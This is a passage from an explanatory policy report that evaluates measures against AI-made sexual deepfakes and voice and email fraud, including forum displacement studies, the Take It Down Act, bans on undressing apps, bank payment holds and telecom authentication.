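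Simply comparing activity before and after the events would be misleading, because these sites were changing anyway. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the events. Software searches for a weighted mix of other sections of the same site, such as those for ordinary pornography, that closely tracked the fakes section before the events. Suppose that 60% of one section's posts plus 40% of another's closely matched the number of fakes posts until April. If those sections then have 1,000 and 500 posts in a week in June, the expected number of fakes posts is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500, or 800. If the real number is 950, there were 150 more posts than expected.

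To find out whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the law's target, and compared this ratio:

ratio = average squared gap after the events ÷ average squared gap before them

A section with a high ratio followed its mix closely and then departed from it. If the fakes section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the probability of that by luck is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

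| Section | What they counted each week | Average gap | Rank of its ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
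| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Only the "Celebrities" section fell, and the drop could easily be due to chance. Users of Website B also choose their own labels, so some may have posted the same pictures under another heading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the pressure mainly moved the activity to other sites.

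The evidence that activity did not fall is good, but the evidence about why it rose is much weaker. The two events happened a week apart, so the method cannot separate their effects. Posting on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event, at about the time of a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline, the gap was still 763 posts a week. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, which makes its recovery hard to interpret. With only ten sections to compare, the lowest probability the test could give was 0.100.

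The comparison sections also contain mostly ordinary pornography. If AI image tools improved or got cheaper during 2025, fakes would have grown faster than other pornography even without a new law, and the method would have counted the difference as an effect of the law. On Website B, posts labelled "AI-generated" fell slightly until mid-June, then rose sharply. Better tools would explain that pattern at least as well as a sudden migration from MrDeepfakes.

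The study also cannot show whether compulsory removal works, because it ended more than seven months before that duty began. Some sites would probably be beyond the law's reach anyway. Website A seems to be hosted in Belize and, as far as the researchers could tell, ignores removal requests. Website B lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers that have asked it not to host their material. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts disappear within days, so by the time a victim asks, the post may be gone and other people may have saved the picture.

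### The services that forums depend on

A forum where people exchange fakes relies on other websites for most of the work. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. Software labelled the 4chan comments, so the counts below are approximate.

| Service | What forum members use it for | 4chan comments mentioning it |
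|---|---|---|
| File-sharing sites | Passing on customised models and the photographs used to train them | 4,014 |
| Model-hosting sites | Downloading image models | 1,730 |
| Telegram, a messaging app | Private sharing and undressing bots | 1,130 |
| Rentry, a site for publishing pages of text | Instructions and lists of links | 811 |
| Session, an encrypted messaging app that asks for no personal details | Sharing images that members consider too extreme or legally risky for a public forum | 547 |

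Each service can remove material or close accounts, but users can often replace them. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai removed models that reproduce real people. 4chan users then complained about missing celebrity models and made new ones to share privately. Mentions of such tools rose in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as a possible shift away from Civitai. The data begin on 9 June, after Civitai's change, so they don't show how common mentions were before it. Sites can also get around payment companies. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite Civitai, which moved to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment processor withdrew.

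Cutting offenders' rewards may work better than removing the material they share. Many undressing apps give users free credits for bringing in customers, and two-thirds of the 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that named such an app contained a referral link. In October 2025 the most frequently mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell steeply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps, and the researchers did not measure how many pictures people made. But if app stores or payment firms excluded apps that run referral schemes, they would make it harder for those apps to use their cheapest form of advertising.

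Forum users who teach others to make fakes are another possible target. People who shared instructions or answered technical questions wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan comments, but of 71 named users who began posting fakes during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with one of them. This does not prove that the teaching made the difference, since people who already want to make fakes are likely to ask for help, and more than 95% of posts were anonymous. But users had a strong reason to learn, because only 62 of 17,702 requests for a picture got a response that the researchers could identify. The Take It Down Act covers people who publish fakes and platforms that host them, but not people who teach, ask for pictures or advertise the tools.

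### Compulsory removal since May 2026

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, eight and a half years after the first deepfakes forum opened on Reddit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and runs a website where victims can report platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

An experiment on X suggests that a legal duty could greatly affect whether platforms remove non-consensual nude images. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures of people who did not exist. They reported 25 as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and 25 under X's own rules on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks. The sample is small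 and covers one platform, but chance could not plausibly explain such a large difference. The researchers ran the test in 2024, before the law also covered reports of intimate images, so it does not show what X does now.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and websites, which found that all but Apple's App Store had some way to report intimate fakes by the law's deadline. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account. A student at Cornell Tech also found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results.

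People outside the platforms cannot easily check how removal requests are handled. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act does not require platforms to publish statistics on removals and urges them to do so voluntarily. A useful report would include the number of requests, the share granted, the median time taken and the number of pictures later restored. Advocates told Axios, in *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), that platforms also disclose too little about how they decide which posts to remove.

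A platform risks a large fine if it keeps an illegal picture, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that platforms will therefore remove too much, including consensual work by sex workers, images of trans people and political speech. She also expects the government to enforce the Act less strictly against companies close to it, particularly X.

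Qiwei Li, who led the experiment on X, notes that even with this duty, victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them and start again when they reappear elsewhere. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, and Meta does this by matching digital fingerprints of known images. But an offender can use AI to make a new fake from the same photograph in seconds, and a fingerprint that matches only identical copies will miss it.

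Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal part of the Act. In April 2026, *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026) announced the first conviction, of an Ohio man who had used more than 100 AI models to make and distribute sexual images of women and minors. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, but his crimes also included threats of violence, so the sentence does not show what someone who only posted fakes should expect.

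In June, American authorities seized two website addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted them to the site, and French police arrested someone in Nice. Hosting a site abroad therefore does not always protect it. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by an American law firm, mentions two more arrests in New York.

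These cases increase the penalty much more than the chance of receiving it. Nearly 11,000 people contributed to Website A's fakes section in the period Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, so a handful of arrests changes each person's chance of being arrested very little. 4chan users in the forum study knew about the law and mostly dismissed it. In October 2025, one was asked whether the police had arrested anybody and answered that people posted celebrity fakes every day.

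### Bans on undressing apps

A website that makes fake nudes from people's photographs may send the result only to its customer, so a law about publishing pictures is poorly suited to stopping it. The day after the removal duty began, the FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer such tools. The letters warned that the companies appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal, but made no formal findings. A company could satisfy that complaint by adding a request form and keep selling the service.

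A ban on the tools goes further. The European Union added one to its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. It covers AI undressing apps and AI-made sexual images of children, and makes the tools' providers responsible. The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Regulators will find it easiest to enforce against companies that want European customers, advertising or a place in the main app stores. It will do less about programs people run at home.

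Britain has concentrated on people who make the pictures and on platforms. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. This covers the requests on 4chan that the American law leaves out. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal material, and the regulator, Ofcom, has fined 4chan for failing to comply. 4chan has challenged the enforcement.

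Defining the banned tool is difficult. The US state of Minnesota banned "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology site Techdirt, despises the apps but argues that the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Fashion designers and medical illustrators may use the same program as a stalker. A ban on every program capable of the abuse would include ordinary image editors, but a ban on only the apps sold for that purpose would let sellers avoid the law by changing their advertisements.

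### Banks

A fraudster can replace a blocked website or telephone number, but still has to get the money out of the victim's account. The bank can therefore guard against almost every kind of fraud, including kinds not yet invented.

The simplest protection for a company is a call-back rule. An employee who receives an unusual payment request rings the person who supposedly made it, on a number already on file. In the earlier invented example of a fake video call to a finance office, an offender could spend up to $400 on each attempt and still break even. If call-backs stopped nine out of ten such frauds, the chance of success would fall from 2% to 0.2%. That limit would fall to 0.002 × $50,000 − 0.01 × $60,000, or −$500, so the fraud would not be worth attempting even if the video were free. The rule fails if staff ignore it when the boss sounds angry, or if they ring a number that the caller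 gave them.

Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously they had to send or refuse it by the end of the next business day. A delay helps against frauds that depend on urgency because it gives the victim time to calm down and talk to somebody else. But delays hurt honest customers when they hold up a house purchase or an emergency transfer.

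Since 7 October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before that, a bank that let a criminal open an account usually lost nothing when victims paid into it. Making banks bear the loss follows the logic of Farrell's comparison between phone cloning and phone theft.

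The fraud figures do not yet show a clear effect from the new duty. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, criminals tricked people into sending £460 million in about 232,000 cases in 2023, and £451 million in about 186,000 cases in 2024. The number of cases fell by a fifth, but the average loss rose from about £2,000 to £2,400. The duty applied for less than three months of 2024, so it cannot explain most of the fall in cases. In the first half of 2025, when it applied throughout, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier.

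Reimbursement helps victims even if fraud continues, but some customers may take less care if they expect to get their money back, and criminals may pose as victims. The rules also exclude larger companies and payments abroad, so they would not have covered the British energy company that sent €220,000 to Hungary.

### Telephone companies

Fraudsters often make a call appear to come from a number that the victim trusts. American regulators responded by requiring large telephone companies to introduce a system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 2021. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that includes a rating of how sure the company is that the caller may use the number. The receiving company checks the signature and can warn the customer or block the call.

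The system authenticates only the telephone number, so a criminal who rents a number legitimately can get a good grade and then speak in anybody's voice. The signature can also disappear when a call passes through older equipment, and the grade is only as reliable as the company that gives it. For example, the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters falsely displayed the number of a local Democratic politician, but Lingo Telecom, the company that carried them, gave them the highest grade. Lingo later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

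That call also prompted the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, to rule on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one. The ruling gave authorities and recipients a clear basis for suing people who make automated calls in a cloned voice. It does little to stop distress scams, because someone who pretends to be a kidnapped daughter is already committing a serious crime, and a rule on consent is unlikely to deter them.

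Telephone measures help mainly by reducing the number of attempts. A scam that calls thousands of families needs many lines, and a telephone company can notice one customer making thousands of short calls. A fraudster who has researched one company and makes three calls, as in the 2019 case, looks like any other customer.

### Email and search companies

In February 2024 Google introduced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders must prove that their messages come from the domain shown in the sender's address, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users had received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction.

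That is a large change, but it measures compliance with the rule, not the amount of spam. Some of the reduction comes from honest companies correcting their settings, and spammers can register and authenticate domains too. The limit on complaints is harder to evade because it depends on how recipients react. If a spammer sends 100,000 messages and 400 people report them, the complaint rate is 0.4%. Rewriting every message with a language model helps the spammer only if it makes people complain less.

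Google changed its search rules a month later. It had already penalised pages generated automatically to manipulate rankings. The new rule covers any mass production of unhelpful pages for that purpose, whether by people, software or both. Google first expected the changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40% and later reported a 45% cut. Google defined low quality and measured the change itself, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Hughes and colleagues found criminal forum users editing generated pages by hand, which is independent evidence that the rules make spammers do some extra work.

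### Does blocking only move offenders?

People who doubt all these measures argue that offenders will go elsewhere. The history of sexual deepfakes seems to support them, since MrDeepfakes opened about a week after Reddit closed its deepfakes forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention a similar case from 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction.

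Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in physical places, and have usually found it to be partial. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found signs of displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in nearby crime that the project had not targeted, perhaps because offenders did not know where the protection ended. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the project achieved. An earlier review by René Hesseling covered 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and none found that all the crime had moved.

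These reviews may be too optimistic about the internet, because a forum member only has to open another page, whereas a burglar who gives up one estate has to travel to another and learn its streets. Researchers can also miss displacement because they do not know where to look. Under the expected gain formula, displacement should be greatest for profitable crimes and committed offenders, and least for casual abuse. If blocking one tool leaves an alternative that costs $100 more per attempt, a fraudster who expected to gain $150 still expects $50 and will switch, but a prankster who expected to gain $3.90 will probably stop.

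A rough calculation puts the forum study in proportion:

share displaced = increase elsewhere ÷ decrease where offenders were blocked

If a closure prevents 100 posts a week on one site and 30 more appear elsewhere, the displaced share is 30%. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts by late 2023, almost six years after it opened, or roughly 160 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. That would make the share about 460%, which is impossible if people only moved their posts from one site to another. The comparison is imperfect because some posts on MrDeepfakes were elaborate videos and its weekly output may have grown by 2025. But the size of the gap suggests that most of the increase was new activity, from new users or better tools. The study is therefore weak evidence that blocking fails, but stronger evidence that closing one site does little when the supply of easy-to-use tools is growing.

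Reddit's experience also shows both effects. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise research on earlier bans of hateful forums, which found that some bans reduced activity on the site that imposed them, while others led people to regroup in less visible places. A smaller, less visible group still does harm, but casual visitors are less likely to find and join it.

### Protection that works whatever the tool

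When a caller poses as a customer's grandson to get money, a bank that holds the payment for three or four days gives the customer time to reach the real grandson. The delay works the same way whether the fraudster cloned the voice with ElevenLabs, had someone imitate it or relied on a bad line. The bank does not have to identify the method, which is useful because victims, investigators and trained listeners often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned, and a detector that recognises this year's voices may miss next year's. It also does not have to predict which tool criminals will adopt.

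It also does not matter whether someone used AI when people call back on a known number, when email providers limit spam complaints against bulk senders, or when platforms remove an intimate picture because the person in it did not consent. The Take It Down Act covers both real and fake images, so victims do not have to prove how a picture was made. A law or filter that applied only to AI images would give offenders a reason to claim that a picture was real, and the picture would stay online while the platform tried to determine whether it was.

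Protection after the deception works best where the offender still needs something from the target, such as a transfer or a password. A humiliating picture does its damage as soon as people see it, and there is no payment for a bank to hold. The nearest equivalent for those offences is for platforms to delay publishing an intimate image until they have checked for consent. That would inconvenience people who post lawful nude pictures of themselves, but platforms would not have to decide whether an image came from a camera or an AI model.
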